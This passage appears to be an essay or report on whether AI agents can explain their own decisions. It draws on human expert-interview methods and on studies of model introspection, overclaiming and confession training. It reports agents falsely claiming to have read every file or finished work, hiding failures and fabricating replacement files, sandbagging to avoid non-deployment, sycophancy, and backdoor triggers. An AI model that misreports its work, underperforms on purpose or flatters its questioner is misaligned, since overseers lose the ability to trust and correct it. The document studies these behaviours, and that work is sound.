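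Models can describe some habits they picked up purely from examples, so they are not simply like experts with automatic skills. In *Tell me about yourself*, also from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained them further on a narrow set of examples. In one set the model always took the riskier option, and in another it wrote computer code with security flaws. No example described the pattern, but when asked about themselves afterwards, the models could say that they were inclined to take risks or that their code was insecure.

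A person who picked up a habit by copying colleagues may be unable to put it into words. *Looking Inward* suggests that models may differ, because those that had learned to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour.

The result conflicts with the addition case less than it seems to. "Risk-seeking" and "insecure" are ordinary words, and a model that has shifted towards risk in general may apply the word to itself for the same reason it picks the gamble. There is no ordinary word for estimating a total while looking up its last digit. Models may be able to name a habit when the language already has a name for it, but have much more trouble describing the details of how they carry it out.

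Another result from the same research fits this reading. Betley and colleagues trained some models to behave unusually only when a particular trigger appeared in the text. The models could sometimes identify that they had this conditional behavior, but by default they could not state the trigger.

### Factors that a model can name but not weigh

The prediction study by Mayne and colleagues offers a third kind of evidence. In the income data, an explanation was more likely to mislead every reader when the second person had a different level of education. The increase was about 40 percent according to the paper's text and 60 percent according to its chart. For a different occupation, the increases were about 25 and 29 percent, respectively. Differences in sex, race and age did not have this effect.

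The models did not lack the words, since anyone explaining a guess about income would mention education and occupation. But a model can write that a master's degree suggests a higher income without conveying how much the degree counts, or whether it counts for less in someone who works part-time. Likewise, the clerk may truthfully say that she considers an item's price but not know at what price she would start refusing.

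Part of the pattern may arise because some features had little influence. If changing someone's sex or race rarely changed the model's answer, an explanation that ignored them would not have misled anyone. But influence alone doesn't account for the results. In the breast cancer data, the degree of malignancy affected the models' answers more than any other feature, yet changing it did not make misleading explanations more likely. Models seem able to convey the role of some important factors but not others, and Mayne and colleagues do not establish why. Models don't always fail at this, since those that Plunkett and colleagues trained to make choices could report how heavily they weighed each factor with moderate accuracy.

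### When nothing marks the gap

Experts often show when they can't put a skill into words. They pause, say that it depends, move their hands or offer to demonstrate. An interviewer can then tell that there is a skill worth examining, and roughly where in the job it comes. The model that explained its addition gave no such sign and described the schoolbook method where a person might have said "I just see it".

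People also sometimes give faulty explanations instead of falling silent. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 percent of their automated decisions and strategies, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. Feldon's researchers gave both inaccurate and incomplete explanations. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree. When people reach the limit of what they know, they sometimes hesitate and sometimes cover the gap, while a model that knows a textbook answer tends to give it.

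A model's admission of ignorance may depend on something other than whether it has the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher whose name it did not recognise, it replied that it couldn't do so with confidence. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. Their tracing suggested that the model tends by default to say it cannot answer, and that recognising a name suppresses this tendency even if the model lacks the requested fact. In another test, when asked for the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

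These few examples come from one small model that newer models have long since surpassed. If the mechanism is common, though, it makes models' answers to questions about everyday work less reliable. Refunds, like sums, are familiar from training data, so a model asked how it handled one has strong cues that it can answer.

Asking a model how confident it is may partly make up for the missing hesitation. In early experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped predictors more when the model had expressed higher confidence. In *Looking Inward*, the trained models' confidence in predictions of their own behaviour also matched how often they were right. A shop could use such ratings to decide which of an agent's explanations to check first. But a rating covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show which step is uncertain the way a surgeon's pause can.

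### The adjustments missing from the refund accounts

In the omission studies, the surgeons left out decisions more often than actions. This is worrying for Safety-II researchers, who are looking for unwritten adjustments, because a hospital can film a surgeon's actions but needs her to say what she noticed and what would have made her do something else.

Transcripts are only partly useful for agents too, since they list the actions but not the condition that made the agent act. A textbook answer about that condition does more harm than no answer. If the clerk says she can't explain how she handles angry customers, the investigator knows there is more to find out. If the agent replies that it read the message, checked the policy, considered the circumstances and chose a fair outcome, the investigator may write down a procedure that looks complete, conclude that no adjustment took place, and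 so mistake work-as-imagined for work-as-done.

In the kettle case, the clerk would probably not mention what she does every day. For example, she may look up the delivery date as soon as she sees the name of a courier that is often late. She would say so if asked what made her check, and interviews with experts include prompts of this kind. It would be harder to learn how she judged whether the threat was serious. She might say only that the message "sounded like someone who'd had a bad week", but the investigator could still learn from this vague remark that tone played a part.

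The agent would readily mention the delivery date, which is in the record and is a respectable reason. It would be more likely to leave out a condition that never appeared in its working. For example, it might waive the limit for items under about £50 and enforce it above that, although nobody set such a threshold and no document contains one. It might also have absorbed from its training data a general custom that shops give way to unhappy customers over small sums, and applied it as if it were this shop's own. The clerk learned from her colleagues how flexibly they apply the rules there, but the agent may have learned only how flexibly staff apply them in most shops that people write about. Its account would not distinguish the general custom from the shop's own, because textbook explanations of refunds also include general customs.

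The outcome could be different if the shop had fine-tuned the agent on several thousand of its clerks' past decisions. The results of Betley and colleagues suggest that such an agent might be able to report that it is lenient about late parcels, even if it had learned this habit only from the clerks' example and no clerk or policy had ever stated it. Nobody appears to have tried this with refunds, and the models that could not name their triggers are a reason for caution. The agent might report that it is sometimes lenient but be unable to say when, which the manager would need to know to amend the policy.

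## Reasons to give a misleading account

Confabulation, hindsight and tacit skill prevent even a willing speaker from giving a true account. A speaker may also have a reason not to give a true account when she could. For example, the clerk remembers that the threat unsettled her, but she knows that the manager despises staff who give in to threats.

An investigator can sometimes distinguish inability from incentive by changing the consequences of the answer. If the clerk tells a different story once she is sure nobody will repeat it, she was holding something back. If her story stays the same, she may be unable to give a better account, or she may not believe the promise of confidentiality.

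### What pilots keep from the safety department

People hold back for fear of blame, out of loyalty to colleagues, and to protect workarounds they find useful. Steen, Norman and colleagues (2024) describe all three reasons in *Dark knights*, a study of one European airline. The airline leases its aircraft and crews to other carriers, so its pilots constantly meet unfamiliar destinations and procedures. The researchers held separate group interviews with nine pilots, three people from the airline's safety department and six inspectors from the national aviation authority.

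The pilots admitted that when nobody was checking, they often deviated from the minimum fuel procedures to stay on time. One reported following the procedures during a check, "but then we adapt again!" Another described waking up too tired to fly when no replacement was on standby. The pilot could call in sick and face possible consequences, or fly anyway. Pilots were also reluctant to call in sick out of loyalty to the colleagues who would have to do their work.

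The pilots had also each devised their own ways of coping with the changing procedures. One kept a "little black notebook" as a homemade operating manual. A member of the safety department worried that if 50 captains each had their own procedures, first officers would no longer know which ones applied. A pilot who expects that reaction has a reason to hide her notebook even if nobody would punish her, since she could lose a tool she relies on. But as one pilot pointed out, when crews quietly solve a problem, the people responsible for the procedures never learn that it exists.

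Steen and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to fear of sanctions. They inferred some of it from silences and body language, which others might read differently, and the airline's work is unusually varied. Still, the pilots, who took part anonymously, told interviewers about habits they hid from official checks, so they were clearly able to describe them. In other cases, the pilots were unable to give an account. When busy, they sometimes missed small signs and learned what they had done only when the airline's flight data monitoring flagged it, so a promise of anonymity would not have produced an account any sooner.

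### Whether protection brings candour

Many hospitals and airlines try to remove the fear of blame with a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes so that staff will report them. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, found that nurses overwhelmingly feared for their standing, reputation, income or legal position. *From blame to learning* notes that nurses are especially reluctant to speak up about events that involve doctors or senior staff. According to *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture*, staff also stay silent because they doubt that a report will change anything, a doubt that protection from punishment does not address.

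It is harder to show that a just culture makes people more candid. The review concludes that nurses who feel supported by their managers will report most adverse events, but much of the research relies on what nurses say about their own willingness. Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed (2025), in *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns' willingness to report*, surveyed 163 nurse interns in five Egyptian hospitals about just culture and whether they would report near misses. Such a survey can show that the two are correlated, but not that just culture made the interns more willing or that they would file the reports. An intern who fears blame may also be careful about what she writes on a questionnaire. Even a rise in filed reports could reflect more incidents rather than more candour.

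Another limit of a just culture is that it deals with mistakes, and the kettle refund was a success. The clerk may believe that nobody will punish her and still expect the manager to forbid her habit of granting refunds when the sum is small. Sujan's hassle narratives partly avoid this problem, since staff describe annoyances and someone in their own unit reads the accounts.

### How training can favour a good-looking report

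The refund agent has no job or reputation to protect, but its training may have favoured some kinds of report over others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test. Reading a final report takes a minute, while checking the work behind it can mean going through hundreds of actions. If a grader gives a confident report of unfinished work a higher score than a frank one, training will make the model more likely to write confident reports.

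Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest two ways training could lead a model to claim work it has not done. During training, the model may have made such claims without the grader noticing. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming it. The difference would then appear only on longer jobs, where doing the work takes far more effort than claiming it. They did not test either explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

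METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to finish them or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

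### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues measured false claims by giving agents more reading than they were likely to finish. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full, and the instructions did not encourage dishonesty. They then checked each agent's report against its transcript, counting a file as opened if the model had received even one line that appeared only in that file.

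The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Only about a fifth of the reports admitted it. The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they did, as the results for six of them show:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
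|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |

The false claims hid real failures. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8 percent), but their readers would at least know to look again.

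These rates apply to demanding work. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

Misreporting is also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2 percent). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3 percent overstated how far the work had succeeded. Users needed 4.3 more messages on average to sort out such a claim. The conversations came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so results may differ for company projects.

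Most of these agents had done real work. One merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another tested a plug-in against a simulated service and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in then froze. Neither agent necessarily had any sign that its claim was false. The 37.2 percent figure therefore mixes honest mistakes with any false claims that training has added. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is harder to excuse, because its transcript shows which files it opened.

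In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine of the builders' reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This suggests a bias towards good news, since honest mistakes should sometimes make the work sound worse than it was. It doesn't prove that training rewarded such a bias, because an agent usually stops when it thinks the job is finished, so even its honest mistakes about completion will tend to be optimistic.

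Changing the pressure while keeping the task the same gives better evidence of an incentive. *DecepEval* (2026) did this with three kinds of task, and pressure raised the rate of deception in all of them. In one case, the agent was told to deliver immediately and warned that an honest report would bring a penalty. It still understood the defect in the code, but it overstated how much of the work was complete. This resembles the clerk who changes her story when the manager is listening. However, some of the pressure consisted of urging the agent to report success, so part of the effect may be obedience.

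Impossible tasks have a similar effect. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that could not download a file usually concealed the failure, and many made up a replacement.

Developers now track the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with new models, include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misbehaviour. Training against the problem has had limited success so far. After the trouble with o3, OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the three later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

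All of these studies compare claims about actions with records of actions, so none of these rates shows how often agents misstate their reasons.

### A second report, rewarded only for honesty

If graders reward good-looking reports, developers could ask for a second report and reward it separately. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the experiment. Training worked as follows:

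1. The model answers a user's request, and graders score the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities, as usual.
2. A further message asks for a "confession". The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
3. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.
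4. That score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it keeps whatever the cheating earned and gains a reward for the admission.

The researchers then gave the model tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just the violations. If it had misbehaved in half of the tests, for instance, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in eleven.

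In a further experiment, the model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to print the required number after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's real length, and the grader increasingly accepted these answers. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more honest as training went on, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

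Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model that cheats has reason to confess honestly because an admission is easy to check. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a false solution, so cheating earns more reward. Once it has cheated, the model can point to the trick in its confession, and even a weak grader can confirm it. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half of the time, it earns more reward than a second attempt at deception.

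The argument is weaker when the model claims that nothing went wrong. A grader can check that claim only by searching the whole answer for faults, which is as hard as grading the answer. A more capable model might also learn to confess to a trivial fault and leave out a serious one. The experiment was small, and OpenAI presents it as a proof of concept.

According to OpenAI, when confessions missed something, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Confession training seems to have removed much of the incentive to mislead, but the model still cannot report mistakes it has not noticed.

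In one test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, they found that honesty had apparently fallen on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

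They also acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it gets and leave out something nobody thought to ask about. In many of their tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring model did worse when it read the confession than when it read the chain of thought. The refund agent might therefore confess that it paid on day 36 against a 30-day limit, because the policy is an instruction it can check its actions against. It would probably not mention the threat unless the shop had a rule about threats.

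### Confessions and confidential reporting

Confession training and confidential reporting both aim to separate the report from the rewards and penalties for the work. Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can report itself and still keep the reward for the work.

The separation is easier to guarantee for a model, because developers calculate both rewards and can make sure that neither affects the other. A hospital can only promise a nurse that her report won't count against her, and it can't control a lawsuit or her colleagues' opinion of her. But confidential schemes mostly remove a penalty, while confession training also rewards the report. A clerk who earned a bonus for each confession might invent some, and the model did sometimes confess to violations it had not committed. The shop would have to check an agent's confessions against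 the transcript before acting on them.

### Can a model mislead without a motive?

One objection to comparing the agent with the pilots is that the pilots had careers, colleagues and useful notebooks to protect, whereas the agent loses nothing by admitting that it skipped a file. On this view, the agent has no motive to mislead, so its errors should be random, like those of a faulty instrument.

An agent can give a misleading account without having a motive to mislead. If a manufacturer keeps making whichever bathroom scales get the best customer reviews, after a few years its scales may all read slightly low, even though scales have no motives. Training can bias an agent's reports in the same way if graders prefer reports of success. Smyth and colleagues therefore define an overclaim as a statement about the work that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts, whether or not the agent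 intended to mislead.

The objection is more useful as a warning about remedies. A promise of confidentiality works on the clerk because she has something to lose and understands what the promise covers. Telling a deployed agent that nobody will hold its answer against it removes no penalty, because its training is already over. The assurance may still change the answer, as the threats in *DecepEval* did, but only by changing the text the model responds to. The investigator would need to test whether the new answer was more accurate or just more apologetic.

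## Interview techniques for experts, applied to AI agents

The remedies for fear don't help a willing speaker who lacks access to her reasons, has forgotten them or can't put them into words. Researchers have developed interviews for such speakers, in which the interviewer goes over one real event several times and establishes the facts before turning to the reasons. The interviewer rarely asks "why did you do that?" The best known of these interviews are the Critical Decision Method, for skilled workers, and the cognitive interview, for witnesses. Each combines several techniques, which work on people for different reasons. An investigator who wants to use one of these techniques on an AI agent has to ask whether the reason it works on people also applies to the agent.

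### Four passes through one event

The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the Critical Decision Method in 1988 for the US Army Research Institute, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. They were studying fireground commanders, who decide where to send crews and equipment at a fire. They interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, mostly about incidents from the past year. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published the method in 1989. With the refund clerk, it would go as follows:

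1. Choose an event. The interviewer looks for a real case that called for skill and in which the clerk made the decisions herself. The kettle refund qualifies, because simply applying the policy would have led to store credit. She tells the story from beginning to end.
2. Build the timeline. The interviewer puts the events in order, and the clerk corrects mistakes. In the critical incident technique, an older method on which this one draws, the timeline covers both physical events, such as an alarm going off, and what the person thought and perceived, as AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique* explains. Together they mark the points at which she could have acted differently.
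3. Deepen each decision. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she wanted to achieve, what else she could have done and whether the case reminded her of another.
4. Ask what-if questions. What would she have done if the parcel had come on day 2? What might a new colleague have missed?

Each pass avoids a problem with the plain question. If the interviewer asked how she handles late returns in general, the clerk might recite the policy, but a particular afternoon includes details that aren't in any policy. The timeline can show that a reason came too late. If she looked up the delivery date after paying, it can't have been why she paid. In the third pass, the interviewer asks about things she may have noticed and can remember, and the analyst infers the causes. The what-if questions let her react to a new case, which may be easier than stating the rule behind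 her reaction.

The Critical Decision Method was designed for unusual events, but Safety-II researchers want to understand ordinary days. *Designing for implementation* (2026), a study of how trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, used the method only for critical or atypical cases. For routine work, the researchers used a different interview, in which they broke the job into tasks and asked what knowledge each one required. The shop would need something similar to learn about the refunds that nobody remembers.

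### How far to trust the result

*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 36 studies that used the Critical Decision Method, more than used any other method. Neither this popularity nor reliability in the usual sense shows that the accounts are accurate. An account could be wrong even if two analysts mark the same decision points in it and the interviewee repeats it six months later.

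Results also depend on the interviewer. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study of 102 anaesthetists interviewed after simulated emergencies. One of the main practical difficulties was getting a large team of interviewers to use the same technique. Good prompting clearly adds material, as it did for the surgeons describing an emergency operation. But researchers usually can't tell whether the added material is true, because nobody recorded the event.

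Some researchers have therefore recorded the work as it happened. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) put head-mounted cameras on fire commanders at 33 incidents across six UK services. They had the footage coded independently and used it to prompt the commanders' recall. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* had trainee doctors think aloud during real consultations, then used the transcripts in a second interview. A commander who watches her own footage is very unlikely to get the order of events wrong, but the footage can't show what she was thinking.

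### The same passes with an agent

An agent comes with such a recording by default, so the first two passes are easier than with people. An investigator who asks the clerk for a telling case gets one that stuck in the clerk's memory. With the agent, the investigator can search every stored run for refunds that the written policy would not have allowed. She must then give the model the transcript of the run she chooses, because otherwise it can only write about refunds in general.

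The clerk's timeline is evidence about what happened. The agent's transcript already contains its messages and actions in order, so asking the agent for a timeline is useful as a test of its account. If the agent claims to have fetched the order record before drafting the refund, but the transcript has these steps in the opposite order, the investigator has found an error and has reason to doubt the rest. The timeline also covers what the agent "noticed", which the investigator can't check against the transcript.

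The third pass is weakened most when the interviewee is a model. Asking the clerk what she noticed can work because she tends to remember what she paid attention to. A model with the transcript in its context can list anything there that might count as a cue, whether or not it affected what the model did. Its claims about options are a little easier to check. If it says that it considered asking the manager, a mention of the manager in its chain of thought gives the claim some support. Without such a mention, nothing in the record supports the claim, though it could still be true, since the model might have weighed the option without writing about it.

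The question about similar cases suits people particularly well. According to Klein's theory, experts often recognise a familiar type of situation and act on the first workable option, so a remembered case may lead straight to the cue that mattered. An agent usually has no record of its earlier refunds unless the software keeps notes. If it says that the kettle reminded it of a toaster last spring, the investigator should look for a record of the toaster case.

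### The cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, two American psychologists, designed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help the police question witnesses. It originally had four instructions:

- Reinstate the context. Before speaking, the witness pictures the place, the people and her own mood.
- Report everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial.
- Change the order, for example by starting at the end and working backwards.
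- Change perspective, by describing what someone else at the scene would have seen.

The evidence for the cognitive interview as a whole is strong. An early meta-analysis combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. The cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations over ordinary interviews, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28, a small one. Accuracy hardly differed: 85 percent of details were correct in cognitive interviews and 82 percent in ordinary ones. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research and again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. It found no difference in how often witnesses confabulated details, and older adults seemed to benefit even more than younger ones.

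Some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to speak rather than better memory. Horry and colleagues (2020), who studied a version that witnesses complete by themselves, point out that correct and incorrect details tend to increase together. This suggests that people lower their threshold for reporting details they are unsure of. They still don't report everything the first time. In *Are two interviews better than one?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) found that a second cognitive interview produced new details with little loss of accuracy.

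Reinstating the context relies on people remembering more when the cues around them resemble those present at the event. If the clerk pictures the queue and the rain, she may recall that she had just been arguing with the courier. A model has no stored memory of the afternoon for these cues to retrieve. Telling it to picture the queue only adds a sentence about a queue to its input, and it may then describe one that never existed.

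The nearest equivalent is to restore the original text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* had models explain a decision in several ways, including in the same conversation as the decision. Explanations given in the same conversation were the most faithful in 12 of 20 settings (ten models on two tasks). This modestly supports questioning an agent with its original run still in context. If this helps, it does so by giving the model more to read, so urging it to remember adds nothing further.

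The instruction to "report everything" may be partly useful with agents for a different reason. An agent's closing note is short and omits most of its chain of thought, so asking for everything could bring out more of the record. The investigator can check those facts against the transcript, but not which of them influenced the payment. A longer answer may include many that did not, so it gives her a list of possible influences. Asking again in a second session is also unlike interviewing a witness twice, since a witness may remember more. The model writes a new answer from the same text, so any new detail must come from that text, the model's training or the question.

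Telling a story backwards helps people recall it because they fill gaps with what usually happens, which is harder to do in reverse. A model with the transcript can copy out the steps in either direction, and a model without it can make up a typical refund and list its steps in reverse. Asking for another person's perspective invites some guesswork even from a witness. The agent could write a moving account of how the customer felt, but it would only be guessing, because everything it knew about her came from one email and an order record.

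### What-if questions put to a model

If an interviewer asks the clerk what she would have done had the parcel come on day 2, her answer is a prediction about herself that nobody can go back and check. Researchers can check a model's answer by running the changed case. They have done this for a demanding form of the question, in which they ask the model to name a change to its input that would have reversed its decision. They call the model's answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

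*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by Harry Mayne and others, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on income, house prices and heart disease. One test worked like this:

1. The model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000.
2. The researchers ask it to revise those details so that it would have given the opposite answer.
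3. They put the revised description to the model in a new conversation. The explanation is valid if the answer changes.
4. They compare the revision with the smallest change that would have worked. They know what that is because they have already collected the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations of age and education.

When the researchers asked for any change that would alter a prediction, the models nearly always gave a valid one. On income, an average of 97.1 percent of explanations were valid. But the changes were far larger than necessary. To raise a cheaper house's value above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the biggest house the data allowed in 46 percent of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an explanation is true but almost useless, because it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

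The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, which the shop's manager would want to know. Average validity on the income dataset fell to 36.3 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the explanations were wrong about the model's own behaviour. The models typically changed too little. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest change in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent under the looser request, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset.

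The models' poor explanations of their own decisions aren't caused by those decisions being too unstable to describe. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 percent of its invalid explanations failed under every wording. Trouble judging which change is smallest doesn't account for the poor explanations either. In a separate test, the models trained to reason at length picked the closest of four cases at least 98 percent of the time, but they did no better at explaining themselves.

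A more likely cause is that the models do not try to predict their own answers. In the 30 chains of thought that the researchers read from one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to do so. It often referred to the decision as that of another model that it could not examine. Telling it to predict itself step by step raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. The researchers note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

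*An Empirical Study*, which came later, seems more encouraging at first. The researchers asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit texts so that the models' own answers would change. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and most edits stayed close to the original text.

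However, editing a film review requires little self-knowledge. Any competent reader knows that replacing "terrible" with "great" will make a review sound positive, and can predict that a model will agree. Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked as important, as one would expect if they were just better readers. Finding exactly where a particular model draws the line on income takes more than common knowledge, and the earlier study found models poor at it. That study could also measure the smallest possible change, which is impractical for free text. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the rates may be out of date.

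The refund case involves both kinds of question. If the investigator asks what the agent would have done with a parcel that arrived on day 2, the agent can work out the answer from the policy, much as an outsider would. If she asks for the latest return the agent would have accepted, or how mild the threat could have been and still have mattered, she is asking about the agent's own boundary. In a Critical Decision Method interview, the interviewer ordinarily chooses the change herself, which is easier for the agent than having to find one. Either way, the investigator should treat the answer as a prediction and test it by running the changed case.

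### The influence of the questioner

An interviewer's questions can change what a witness remembers. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed this in 1974 with films of car accidents. People who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated higher speeds than those who heard "hit". A week later, they were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none. If the investigator asks the clerk how much the threat worried her, she may later remember being worried even if she wasn't.

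The wording of a question affects a model more directly, because the question becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that training can also encourage sycophancy, because users may give good ratings to answers that agree with them rather than to correct ones. The paper cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model, in OpenAI's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

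Young's hints often moved models to a wrong answer, even though the questions had correct ones. An investigator who asks about a motive also suggests an answer, but she has no established answer to check it against.

Even a neutral question can change the explanation a model gives. In one version of *An Empirical Study*, the researchers asked the model to identify the evidence behind its decision and then edit that evidence. The explanations looked better because the edits were smaller and more closely matched what people considered important, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. The extra step resembles the third pass of the Critical Decision Method, in which the interviewer asks about cues, and it seems to have made the models more likely to choose the evidence a person would choose.

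Interviewers often press a witness by asking whether she is sure. An agent that changes its answer when pressed may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the questioner. Many of the claims that coding agents withdrew after users challenged them had overstated the agents' success. But a model inclined to agree could withdraw a true claim just as readily, so the investigator learns little from the change alone.

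She can check whether her wording shaped the agent's answer by starting several copies of the agent from the same transcript, then telling some that a colleague suspects the threat and others that a colleague suspects the delivery date. She can't do this with the clerk, who would remember the first version of the question when she asked the second. If each copy confirms the suspicion it was told about, she should ignore all their answers. If they all give the same reason, her wording probably didn't produce it, although the reason may still be wrong.

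### What people have tried so far

The most developed procedure borrows from the army. After-Action Review is a structured discussion that the US Army introduced in the 1970s, in which soldiers go over what should have happened in an exercise, what did happen and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for judging an AI that played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. After a tutorial on the rules and the AI's objectives, an assessor repeated these steps every few rounds:

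1. She says what she thinks should happen next.
2. She watches the rounds and describes what happened.
3. She explains why she thinks it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does she see the AI's own explanation.
4. She says whether she would let the AI make such decisions for her, and what she would change.

The facilitator puts every question to the human assessor and none to the AI. The AI's explanation was also nonverbal. One version displayed the moves it had considered and the game states it expected to follow. In two small qualitative studies, participants reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and some could show that the AI's predictions were wrong by comparing them with what happened next. The studies don't show that the procedure made the assessors' judgements more accurate, but its order is worth copying. An investigator who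 writes down her own explanation of the kettle refund before she reads the agent's can see whether the agent has added anything, and is less likely to adopt a fluent account as her own.

Ezell and colleagues draw on accident investigation. They sort the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training or the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as a faulty tool) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). To find out which applied, they ask developers and operators to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give investigators access on request. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history, but limits on how often it can query the database sometimes prevent this, so it gives generic advice. Investigators would see the cause in the log of the failed query,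 even if the agent never mentioned it.

The proposal covers incidents that cause harm, so a shop that followed it exactly might discard the log of a successful refund. It also relies mainly on records rather than on the agent's later explanations. In the kettle case, the developer's instructions could matter more than any interview if, for instance, they included a sample refund for a kettle.

Some people have simply asked their agents, and their reports are anecdotes. In *On Interviewing My Colleagues*, a blog post narrated by an AI supervisor, three coding agents described mistakes a reviewer could have caught, and all three named confident misreadings of their source texts. One said that its linguistic intuition had produced "a plausible-but-wrong annotation", which left three tests wrong for dozens of revisions. The supervisor could check that claim against the textbook and the project's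 history. The general diagnosis that language models make plausible mistakes is less informative, because a model could have learned it from its training data.

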